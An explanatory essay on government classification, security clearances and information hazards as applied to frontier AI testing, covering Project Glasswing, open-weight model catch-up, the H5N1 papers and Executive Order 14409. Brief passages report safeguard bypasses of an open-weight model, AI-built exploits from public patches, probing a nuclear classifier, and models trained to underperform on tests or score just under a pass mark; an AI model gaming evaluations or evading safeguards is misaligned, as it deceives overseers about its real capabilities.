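# Classification, security clearances and secrecy in AI risk policy

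## How classification and security clearances work

Classified information is information that a government has formally marked as harmful to national security if disclosed, and that only authorised people may see. A security clearance is a government's finding, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with classified information up to a given level. Governments built this system to protect war plans, codes and informants, and now also use it to protect some of what they learn about artificial intelligence. In June 2026, the US executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models.

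The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. In a cyber evaluation, for instance, testers might give a model fifty programs with known security flaws, allow it the same tools and time for each, and count how many it breaks into. The count depends a good deal on the number of attempts, the tools and the instructions, so a reader who has only the score cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a test that made too little effort to bring out the model's abilities. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs such tests in the United States, and its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

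### What the US government may classify

American classification rules come far more from presidents than from Congress. Franklin Roosevelt issued the first executive order on classification in 1940, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*, and later presidents have repeatedly replaced their predecessors' orders. The current rules are in *Executive Order 13526*, which Barack Obama signed in 2009. Lauren Harper still treated it as the governing order in September 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which a separate statute makes secret from the moment it is created.

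The three classification levels differ only in how much damage to national security officials could reasonably expect from disclosure. Information is Confidential if disclosure would cause damage, Secret if the damage would be "serious", and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". The official must be able to identify or describe the damage, but the order gives no further test for distinguishing serious damage from ordinary damage. "National security" means national defence or foreign relations, so even an alarming finding that a chatbot gives bad medical advice would not normally qualify.

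Before any of this applies, the information has to meet other conditions. The government must own it, control it, or have produced it or had it produced. It must also fall into one of eight categories. Military plans and intelligence sources are the obvious ones, but AI test results could plausibly fit under three others:

- scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security
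- vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure
- the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction

The condition about ownership and control matters for AI because private companies build the models. If a company tests its own model for its own purposes and keeps the results to itself, officials cannot classify those results under the order. If CAISI runs the same test, the government has produced the results, and officials may classify them if the other conditions are met.

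Officials may also classify a collection of individually harmless facts if together they reveal something that meets the standard for classification. They might, for example, classify a table that combines public test scores for twenty models and shows which defences fail against which model.

Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and the officials they designate in writing can make an original decision to classify information. Everyone else classifies derivatively, which requires no special authority. An analyst who summarises a Secret document copies its marking onto the summary, and one who follows a classification guide (a list of which facts about a subject are classified, and at what level) applies the marking the guide specifies.

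The order also bars officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of something that needs no protection. They may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. If they have significant doubt about whether to classify information, they must leave it unclassified, and if they have significant doubt about the level, they must choose the lower one.

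These rules are fairly liberal on paper, but their enforcement is weak. People with authorised access may challenge a marking and appeal to an interagency panel. Outsiders cannot sue to enforce the order, but they can sue under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records subject to listed exemptions. A court can then check whether the agency classified the record properly, though judges tend to defer to the agency. If someone requests a document that has never been classified, the agency may still classify it in response, provided a senior official takes personal charge of the decision.

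### How a secret expires

The official who classifies information must set a date or event at which the classification ends. The default is ten years and the ordinary maximum is 25. No information may stay classified indefinitely. Records of permanent historical value are automatically declassified at the end of their 25th year unless the agency head invokes one of nine exemptions, which cover, for example, information that would help with weapons of mass destruction or reveal current vulnerabilities in infrastructure. Most exempted records are declassified at 50 years, and nearly all the rest at 75.

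These classification periods suit diplomatic cables but are too long for AI, because a frontier model is out of date within a year or two. A test report released after ten years will mainly be of historical interest.

Information can also be declassified sooner. Anyone who can describe a document well enough for the agency to find it may, with some exceptions, request a declassification review and appeal a refusal to the interagency panel. An agency head may also release information that still meets the standard for classification if the public interest outweighs the damage, but the order reserves this for exceptional cases and leaves it to the official's discretion. Leaked information stays classified, even if it has been widely published, until someone with authority declassifies it.

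Senior officials can release sensitive material within hours, even though routine reports can stay classified for decades. The director of national intelligence may declassify material on intelligence sources and methods after consulting the head of the agency that produced it. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants*, reported the president's description of the powers of Bill Pulte, then the acting director, and a former official's warning that using them carelessly could expose "cyber exploits" and get people killed.

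### How a person gets to read a secret

Before someone can apply for a clearance, an agency must establish that they need access to classified information, usually because of a job or a contract. The candidate then fills in a long questionnaire about employers, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal history, and investigators check the answers. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency performs about 95 percent of federal background investigations, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress. An adjudicator, usually at the employing agency, reviews the file and decides whether to grant the clearance. The process takes months.

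Vetting continues after a clearance is granted. The government used to reinvestigate people at fixed intervals. The Defense agency ended that practice, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of vetting reform. Automated checks of criminal and other records now run continuously, and an alert can start a new inquiry.

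A clearance makes a person eligible for access to classified material but does not by itself give them access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023). The person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement, which normally binds for life, and have a need to know. This means that someone in the executive branch has decided that they require the specific information to carry out, or help with, an authorised government function. Expertise alone does not establish a need to know, so the country's best specialist in AI-driven hacking could hold a Top Secret clearance and still not be entitled to read a Secret report on the subject.

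For the most sensitive material, officials add compartments, each with its own list of readers. Intelligence agencies handle material about sources and methods as "sensitive compartmented information". Other secrets may go into a special access program. Ordinarily, only six senior officials and their deputies can create one, and only where a statute requires it or where the threat is exceptional and the normal rules would not suffice. The Information Security Oversight Office, the National Archives unit that supervises the classification system, normally has access to these programs, but in extreme cases an agency head can restrict that access to the office's director alone.

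People read compartmented material in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room built to prevent eavesdropping. They cannot bring in phones or take out notes. Classified computer networks are separate from the internet, so a reader cannot run the data through her usual software or send a confusing paragraph to a colleague at another university.

Prepublication review requires people who have held certain access to submit their writing to the government before publishing it, even after they leave the job. It typically applies to those who worked for an intelligence agency or saw compartmented material. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take the earnings from a book by Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, because he had breached his agreement to submit it for review. The government had conceded for the purposes of the case that the book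 revealed nothing classified. Authors cannot contest a reviewer's cuts through the ordinary channels, because the procedures in the 2009 order for challenging classifications and requesting declassification do not cover documents under prepublication review.

People who mishandle secrets can face a reprimand, suspension, dismissal or loss of access, which in many careers amounts to dismissal. Under the Espionage Act, unlawfully passing on national defence information carries up to ten years in prison per count. The White House order provides administrative sanctions for officials who improperly disclose information and for those who knowingly, wilfully or negligently classify what they should not, but improper classification carries no comparable prison term.

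Britain has three classification levels, Official, Secret and Top Secret. Official covers nearly all routine government work, so a UK AISI report is classified from the first draft. An Official classification is therefore little indication that a document is sensitive, and reading Official material requires only basic employment checks. Regular access to Secret material requires a Security Check, and regular access to Top Secret material requires the more intrusive Developed Vetting. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes certain disclosures a crime. For most officials, the prosecution must show that the disclosure was damaging, but members of the intelligence services commit an offence by disclosing without authority anything they learned in that work. The Act contains no public-interest defence. British freedom of information law exempts material on national security grounds and material from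 the intelligence agencies.

### Four things that are not classification

Officials may decline to share a document for at least four reasons other than classification, and none of these requires the reader to hold a clearance. Even so, a refusal often leaves the impression that the document is classified.

Suppose CAISI tests a new frontier model for its ability to break into computer networks and writes a report. An official might mark the report controlled unclassified information. The White House's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010) created this label to replace the various markings agencies had invented for material that needs protection for reasons such as privacy or security, and it excludes classified information. The report might contain a trade secret, such as the company's unpublished training method, which belongs to the company but which the government has to protect.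 It might be a deliberative document, such as a draft that recommends delaying the model's release. FOIA lets agencies withhold these documents so that officials can argue frankly before a decision. Or CAISI might just not publish the report, which is the most common case and has no legal status.

| Status of the report | Who can read it | What a FOIA request would get | Risk for an official who passes it on |
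|---|---|---|---|
| Classified Secret | People with a Secret or higher clearance, a signed agreement and a need to know | A refusal for the classified parts, or a refusal to confirm that the report exists if its existence is classified | Loss of clearance, dismissal, possible prosecution |
| Controlled unclassified information | Officials, contractors and partners with a lawful government purpose | Whatever no FOIA exemption covers, since the label is not itself a ground for refusal | Discipline; prosecution only if another law applies |
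| Contains trade secrets | The company, people bound by its confidentiality agreements, and officials handling the report | The report without the company's confidential passages | Dismissal and possible prosecution |
| Deliberative | Officials working on the decision, and anyone they choose to show it to | Often the facts, without the opinions and recommendations | Discipline |
| Merely unpublished | Anyone CAISI gives it to | The report, unless an exemption applies | Usually little, unless agency rules forbid it |

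FOIA reaches only federal records. Had the company written the report and kept it, a request would get nothing, whatever the report's status.

A real report would probably mix classified and unclassified material, and the classification rules allow for that. Officials must mark which portions of a document are classified and at what level. When only a small part is classified, they should, whenever practicable, move it into a classified annex and leave the rest unclassified. Classification therefore seldom fully explains why all forty pages are missing.

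### How many people hold clearances

Nobody knows exactly how many people hold US security clearances. The most recent government-wide figure, from GAO, is about 5.4 million people on 1 October 2022, which includes people eligible for a sensitive position as well as those eligible for classified access. The only newer series covers the Department of War, as the Defense Department is now known, which accounts for about 93 percent of the total. The trade site ClearanceJobs used that series to report roughly 5.5 million eligible people in early fiscal 2026, of whom only 2.2 to 2.4 million were "in access", meaning they were actually using the clearance.

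This series omits four intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, and includes people who have left but remain eligible, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*, which run to the third quarter of fiscal 2026. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) counted 4,243,937 eligible people in October 2019, of whom 2,949,756 were in access. The definitions differ, so the gap between 2019 and 2022 should not be read as pure growth.

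The government has struggled to count the people who hold security clearances. In 2011 there was still no official total, and the number was commonly believed to be about 2.5 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Total Number of Security Clearances Still Unknown*. Yet *Tackling the Security Clearance Backlog* (Aftergood, 2018) gives a peak of 5.1 million in 2013. When the Government Accountability Office checked 305 clearance statistics from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024, it found that 191 were inaccurate or incomplete. The agencies were not a random sample, but together they report on over 90 percent of people with clearances.

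### Overclassification

Overclassification means classifying information that does not meet the standard, or classifying it at too high a level. People inside government have long complained about it as much as outsiders have. In 1997 a bipartisan commission led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan found a "culture of secrecy" so entrenched in the executive branch that the commission recommended Congress set the rules by statute and allow classification only where officials could demonstrate a need. Harper notes in her essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that Congress largely ignored the recommendation.

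Congress and the executive branch have continued to acknowledge over-classification. Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. In the White House's *21st Century Government*, the Obama administration presented its own classification order as a remedy for "the problem of over-classification". In January 2022 Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, wrote to two senators that deficiencies in the classification system were undermining national security and democratic aims by keeping officials from sharing information in time. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reports that the department is looking for easier ways to manage a growing volume of classified material.

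This is good evidence that the problem exists, because the people who run the system have little reason to exaggerate its faults. It is much weaker evidence of the problem's size, because none of it gives a rate, and the growing volume of secrets could partly reflect growth in the total volume of information. Harper advocates openness, but her complaint about the numbers is hard to dispute. The oversight office last published government-wide totals for fiscal 2017 and stopped because the agencies' data were so poor. Spending figures are not much better. ClearanceJobs reports that the recorded cost of clearance investigations fell from $1.5 billion in fiscal 2021 to $300 million in 2023, then rose above $983 million a year later.

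Most classification decisions are derivative, meaning that officials apply a judgment someone else has already made about whether disclosure would do damage. In 2017, officials made 58,501 original decisions and about 49 million derivative ones, more than 800 for every original. An individual who departs from the earlier judgment takes a personal risk for no personal gain. This makes classification guides, which the public may never see, very important for AI. If a guide lists the cyber scores of frontier models as Secret, every later memo, slide and email that mentions a score inherits the marking, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

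## When publishing a finding about AI does harm

Officials often classify too much, but some true information does help people do harm. The usual term for this problem is "information hazard", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Information Hazards* (2011). It means a risk that arises from spreading true information, because the information either causes harm itself or enables someone to cause it.

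Bostrom's typology separates several kinds of information hazard. Specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, are a data hazard. A general idea that is dangerous even without the details is an idea hazard. Drawing attention to a fact that is already public creates an attention hazard, because people with bad intentions may not have known which public facts were worth their time.

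Suppose testers find that a frontier model can break into a common type of hospital database. The working attack code is a data hazard, while the finding that AI models can now break into this database is at most an idea hazard. The testers can cut the code from their report and still publish the finding. To remove the idea hazard, they would have to withhold the finding, which is the part that hospitals and legislators most need.

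### The argument for secrecy

Almost any useful knowledge carries some risk, so calling something an information hazard does not settle whether to keep it secret. The case for secrecy needs four premises:

1. Publication would give attackers something they lack.
2. Attackers could not soon get it another way.
3. The secret will hold.
4. Defenders and researchers do not need the information more than attackers do.

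If all four are true, withholding the information prevents harm, and the drawbacks are acceptable. In practice, each is a matter of degree. If attackers would discover the information themselves within a month, secrecy delays them by only a month, which may or may not be worthwhile. The answers also depend on who the attacker is, since a foreign intelligence service may already know what a criminal gang would learn from the report.

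When the premises are uncertain, people who favour secrecy can reasonably argue for waiting, because a laboratory can publish a withheld report next year but can't take back a published one. But waiting can also do permanent damage, for instance if criminals hack a hospital through a flaw that nobody told it about. The argument also assumes that someone will revisit the decision.

### What attackers gain from publication

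How much a publication helps attackers depends mostly on how much detail it gives. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of severe software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company also published benchmark scores and described a few flaws that the software's maintainers had already patched, but it withheld the model and the details of the unpatched flaws.

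For many of those flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint computed from the details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can check that they match. Anthropic had a commercial reason to advertise what its model could do, so its decision to announce the finding is weak evidence that such an announcement is harmless. Its use of hashes does show that a developer can publish a capability finding without publishing the attack.

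Attackers can also learn from material that nobody meant as a warning. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave the Chinese model GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Because anyone can read the code of open-source software, a fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and users are exposed until they install the update.

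### How soon attackers could get it anyway

GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run or modify it. The developer of a closed model can block dangerous requests and ban users. Once a model's weights are public, users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the copies. The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long a company can keep a capability from the public by withholding its own model.

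Open-weight models trail the best closed models by about half a year in cyber capabilities. In October, Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an open-weight model whose weights came out in November matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks. The gap is shorter on general benchmarks, where Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best open-weight model 93 days behind on 3 December.

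These figures cover only models that anyone can download. A state with its own unreleased model, or a thief who steals a company's weights, does not have to wait for a downloadable one. Attackers, like defenders, can also sometimes find the same flaw without using the same model. The security firm VulnCheck noted in its review of Anthropic's disclosures that another team, AISLE, had found a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

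It is harder to say how often this happens. Anthropic's count of "duplicates" among the flaws it lists doesn't measure how often outsiders find the same flaws. The glossary of its *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that turned out to be the same as another of Anthropic's own findings. In November 2026, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) misread the more than 1,600 duplicates when it suggested that outsiders were finding the flaws first.

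The default ten-year classification period is nearly twenty times as long as open-weight models take to catch up with leading models in cyber capabilities. Parts of an old test report may still be worth keeping secret, such as details of an unrepaired flaw in a government network, but the fact that a model has a particular cyber capability stops being a good reason for secrecy fairly quickly.

### Whether the secret holds

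Defensive information is useless unless defenders have it, but it becomes harder to keep secret as more people share it. Suppose, as an invented example, that each organisation with access has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking in any given month, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak in six months is then about 26 percent with 50 organisations and about 70 percent with 200.

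The real rate could be far lower or higher, and a leak of one flaw matters much less than a leak of the model. Still, the calculation shows why the premise that the secret will hold is in tension with the premise that defenders do not need the information. Telling each additional hospital or software maintainer improves the defence but also makes a leak more likely.

The harm from a leak also depends on the form of the information. A thief can use a leaked model or attack program immediately, while a leaked test score is mostly embarrassing.

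### Whether defenders need it more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing research helps defenders more than it helps attackers. They say the answer depends partly on whether attackers would get the knowledge without publication, which overlaps with the questions above. It also depends on how well each side can absorb and apply the knowledge, and how much effort defenders can put into finding a solution. For publication to favor defenders, an effective solution also has to exist, and defenders have to be able to spread it to everyone at risk.

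Publishing a software flaw often does more good than harm. A maintainer can sometimes write a patch in an afternoon, and millions of machines can download it overnight. Publication also puts pressure on companies that would rather ignore the problem. Many security researchers, who have long experience of this, favour telling the maintainer privately first and publishing after a set period.

Once a method for making a virus more contagious is public, defenders have much less chance of making it harmless than they have with attack code, which a software update can block. They would need a vaccine or a drug, then factories, clinics and willing patients. But fewer people can misuse the biological method, because it takes a laboratory and considerable skill, whereas someone with attack code may need only a laptop.

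Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI researchers had borrowed their ideas about disclosure from computer security and could not assume that openness would help defenders more than attackers in their own field. That still seems right, because the effect of publishing depends on the finding. If someone finds a way past a closed model's safeguards, for example, the developer can change the model on its own servers, perhaps within days, and publishing before then mainly helps attackers.

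If the model is open-weight, the flaw may never be fixed. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer, and published the result anyway. Attackers probably learned little, since the techniques were simple, but defenders learned that they could not rely on the safeguards.

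Some computer security problems are also slow to repair. In late 2026, for example, AI models found weaknesses in widely used cryptography that users can fix only by replacing the encryption method itself.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 and 2012 an American advisory board had to decide whether two papers were too dangerous to publish. The papers concerned H5N1, a bird flu virus that often kills the people it infects but rarely passes between them. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier's at the Erasmus medical centre in Rotterdam had studied changes that could let the virus spread among ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams, and the journals *Nature* and *Science* planned to run the papers.

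The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that others could misuse, spent five and a half weeks on the papers. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that the review involved hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls. On 21 November 2011, the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but restrict access to the methods and data. In Bostrom's terms, the board accepted the idea hazard and tried to contain the data hazard.

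The advice was not binding, but the NIH agreed with it and the journals held the papers back, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that the journals agreed in principle to redact the papers, but only if the US government developed a way to share the missing parts with scientists who needed them.

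No mechanism existed for sharing the redacted details only with people who qualified to see them, and building one was difficult. Many of the people with the strongest case for seeing the details were outside the United States, in countries where the virus was circulating and health workers could watch for the dangerous mutations. Someone would have had to decide who qualified, satisfy the laws of each country involved, and trust every recipient not to pass the file on. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting concluded that nobody could set this up quickly enough, and that redaction was not workable for these two papers.

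The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to communicate Kawaoka's paper in full, and a 12 to 6 vote to communicate Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further scientific review and revision. Both papers appeared within three months.

Advocates of openness can fairly cite this as a case where secrecy failed on practical grounds, but it is less clear that the board's original fear was wrong. A third of those voting still opposed communicating Fouchier's work, and the manuscripts had changed since the autumn. According to the NIH, the board had also considered unpublished epidemiological data and "relevant security information". Outsiders therefore could not check all the evidence that led the board to reverse itself and favour publication.

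### What Project Glasswing bought

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it shared the model through Project Glasswing with a group of large companies, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more. Anthropic chose these partners itself, without a government list. It expected similar capabilities to spread soon to people who would not use them safely, and it wanted defenders to find and repair flaws first.

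The head start lasted a little under six months, close to what Epoch AI's estimate of the lag would predict. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models of similar capability "have now arrived", referring to GLM-5.3. The value of the head start depends on how many flaws people repaired during it.

The public evidence covers only flaws that Anthropic found in open-source software. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported VulnCheck's count from Anthropic's public ledger as of 2 November. The ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and listed 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4 percent of the reported flaws were marked as fixed.

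Anthropic (2026) counted 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported, or 12 percent, on its own dashboard for the same date. The German trade site KIberblick explains in *Glasswing* (2026) that Anthropic includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report, while VulnCheck relied on the ledger's "fixed" label. Anthropic's figure is probably the better measure of repair, though even by that count nearly nine in ten reported flaws have no known patch.

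Both counts leave out what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repaired in their own products, which may be the larger part of the benefit. Anthropic (2026) reported in May that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, one of the partners, contained over five times as many patches as usual. Many of the open-source reports were also recent, so maintainers had had little time to fix the flaws. On the other hand, a patch protects nobody until users install it, and humans had not yet checked most of the 37,966 possible flaws that Anthropic's models had flagged.

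An earlier count gives a rough idea of how quickly flaws are patched. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the figures for 22 May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. Maintainers therefore patched about 530 more over the next five and a half months, or about 100 a month, while the backlog of reported but unpatched flaws grew from about 1,500 to about 4,500. They were patching roughly 2 to 7 percent of the backlog each month, depending on when the reports went out.

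A simple formula, offered purely as an illustration, connects the speed of repair to the length of the head start. Suppose that maintainers receive all the reports on the first day and repair a constant share *r* of the remaining flaws each month. After *w* months they have repaired:

share repaired = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*w*

| Share of remaining flaws repaired each month | After 4 months | After 6 months | After 7 months | After 12 months |
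|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 26% | 30% | 46% |
| 10% | 34% | 47% | 52% | 72% |
| 20% | 59% | 74% | 79% | 93% |

At a repair rate of 5 percent a month, a six-month head start leaves about three quarters of the flaws open when attackers catch up. Doubling the head start to a year would raise the repaired share from 26 to 46 percent. Doubling the repair rate would raise it to 47 percent within the original six months, without requiring anyone to keep a secret for longer. Anthropic can delay its own release, but it cannot control when a competitor publishes an equally capable model. It has more influence over the speed of repair, for instance by paying people to check reports and write patches.

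The formula counts all flaws as equally dangerous, which probably understates Glasswing's benefit. Anthropic says it prioritizes reporting critical and high-severity flaws, and if maintainers also repair the worst ones first, 12 percent of the repairs could prevent much more than 12 percent of the harm. The formula also leaves out whether attackers would have used the flaws at all. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credited to Anthropic. VulnCheck took this as a sign that the danger was overstated, but one would see roughly the same result if maintainers were patching the important flaws in time.

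More reports do not necessarily lead to more repairs. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that by October the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had checked only about 6,000, because human reviewers could not keep up. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, which left the checking to people who are often volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Poireault writes that of the 34 Stenberg had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low severity.

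Withholding the model also denied it to every defender who was not a partner, such as a small software company or a university security team. This exclusion was easier to justify while attackers had nothing comparable. On 6 October, a week after Fasano and colleagues reported that comparable models had arrived, Anthropic expanded a programme that lets qualifying security professionals apply to use its most capable models with fewer restrictions on cyber work.

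## Classified testing of AI models

Anthropic decided for itself what to reveal about Mythos Preview. When a government tests a model, officials decide what to reveal, often jointly with the developer. They can withhold the questions, the methods, the results or the pass mark, which is the score at which the government starts to treat a model differently. A good reason for withholding one of these may not justify withholding the others.

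### What testers withhold

Testers keep the questions secret mainly to keep the test valid. Companies train models on vast amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and a model may answer a question from memory if it was in the training data. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 questions, and someone posts 20 of the 100, picked at random, online with the answers. If the next version memorises those 20 and has not otherwise improved, it will score about 68, and officials may wrongly conclude that it has become more dangerous. A developer that knew the questions could also make its model look safer than it is by training it to fail or refuse them.

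Testers can protect their questions without classifying them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a chemistry test that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI. Scale kept the models from seeing the 600 questions before the test but published the overall results. The roughly 30 frontier models tested generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 percent.

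Test questions about nuclear weapons are themselves sensitive. To test whether a model can help someone design a bomb, an examiner has to write down the correct answers, which nuclear secrecy law protects. An official who then tells a company that its model answered a particular question correctly has confirmed a weapons secret. Examiners probably could not run such a test in the open.

If testers revealed their methods, attackers could copy some of them, especially ways of getting past a model's safeguards. The National Security Agency (NSA), which hacks foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, may also want to conceal techniques it uses itself. But outsiders can learn little from a test score if they don't know how the testers got it.

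Officials may withhold test results to keep an unrepaired flaw secret or to protect the developer's business. They may also do it to avoid explaining why they didn't object to a risky model, though classification rules forbid withholding results for that reason. General findings, as opposed to the details of a flaw, are seldom worth keeping secret for long.

Whether to keep the pass mark secret is harder to decide. Developers who know the mark can tune a model to score just below it, and a foreign government might use it to infer which attacks worry American officials. But a secret mark leaves developers unable to plan, and the public cannot check that officials held two rival companies to the same standard unless officials admit outside assessors, as some have proposed.

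### Open and classified tests in 2024

In October 2024 Joe Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* divided the testing of AI models between a civilian unit, the AI Safety Institute (as CAISI was then called), and the agencies that handle classified information. It made the institute the main point of contact for companies. A law-firm summary, Mondaq's *The Biden Administration Issues National Security Memorandum on AI*, quotes the institute's task as "voluntary pre- and post-public deployment testing" of frontier models.

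Biden told the NSA to develop classified tests of whether models could help with hacking. The Energy Department had to develop tests for nuclear and radiological risks, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The department's systems had to be able to run both classified and unclassified tests.

The division makes most sense for nuclear weapons, where the correct answers are secret. The case for it is less clear for hacking, because testers can learn a great deal by giving a model software with publicly known flaws. Testers learn more from a classified hacking test mainly when it uses flaws the public doesn't know about or copies of real government networks.

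In November 2024 the Commerce Department created the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce to connect the two kinds of testing. The AI Safety Institute chaired the taskforce, whose members came from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health and ten national laboratories. It covered subjects ranging from nuclear and biological security to conventional military uses. Through it, the institute, a small civilian unit, could work with weapons specialists it had little chance of hiring.

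None of this gave the public a right to the results. The institute's first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release but did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that in May 2026 CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and announced that it had renegotiated the two older ones. So before Donald Trump ordered a classified benchmark, CAISI had early access to models from five leading developers, and officials and companies could decide whether to publish the results.

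### A filter built from nuclear secrets

Secret knowledge can sometimes be used to build a tool that people without clearances can use. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the NNSA had built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear technology with Anthropic's chatbot Claude into worrying and harmless ones. The classifier should treat a student's question about how a reactor works as harmless and a request for help with a weapon as worrying.

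The NNSA's specialists knew which questions mattered but could not freely share their knowledge, so they gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish weapons work from energy, medicine and policy. The list was written at a level of sensitivity that the company's engineers could handle. Anthropic turned it into a classifier and tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts. The classifier flagged 94.8 percent of the weapons queries and none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of about 96 percent.

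These figures are encouraging but preliminary. Real users write less predictably than the people or programs that write test prompts, and a few hundred prompts cannot show that false alarms are rare. If the test had included 100 harmless prompts, for example, it might have produced no false alarms even if the actual rate were about 3 percent, or 30,000 in a million harmless conversations. Anthropic found false alarms in real use when news from the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons. It reduced them by having a second system look at related conversations together.

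The arrangement works because Anthropic's staff can see that the classifier has stopped a conversation without learning the physics behind the warning sign. The classifier does leak a little, since someone could in principle work out the warning signs by sending thousands of slightly different questions and comparing the responses. Still, the government protected its secrets and the company got a working safeguard, which is a better result than a classified report that the company's engineers can't read.

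The same approach is harder to apply to a test result. People can benefit from a safeguard without knowing why it works, but a legislator deciding whether a model is too dangerous needs to know some of the reasons behind the result.

### What Executive Order 14409 requires

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security. He had begun his term by telling officials to dismantle Biden's AI rules. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, attributes the shift partly to Mythos and partly to a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models.

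Section 3 of the White House order covers testing. It gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, and put three bodies in charge: the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The order names the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, only as one of those they must consult.

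Clause (a) of the order requires a classified benchmarking process that measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and sets the threshold for calling one a "covered frontier model". A model that could design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The order gives no number or description of the threshold.

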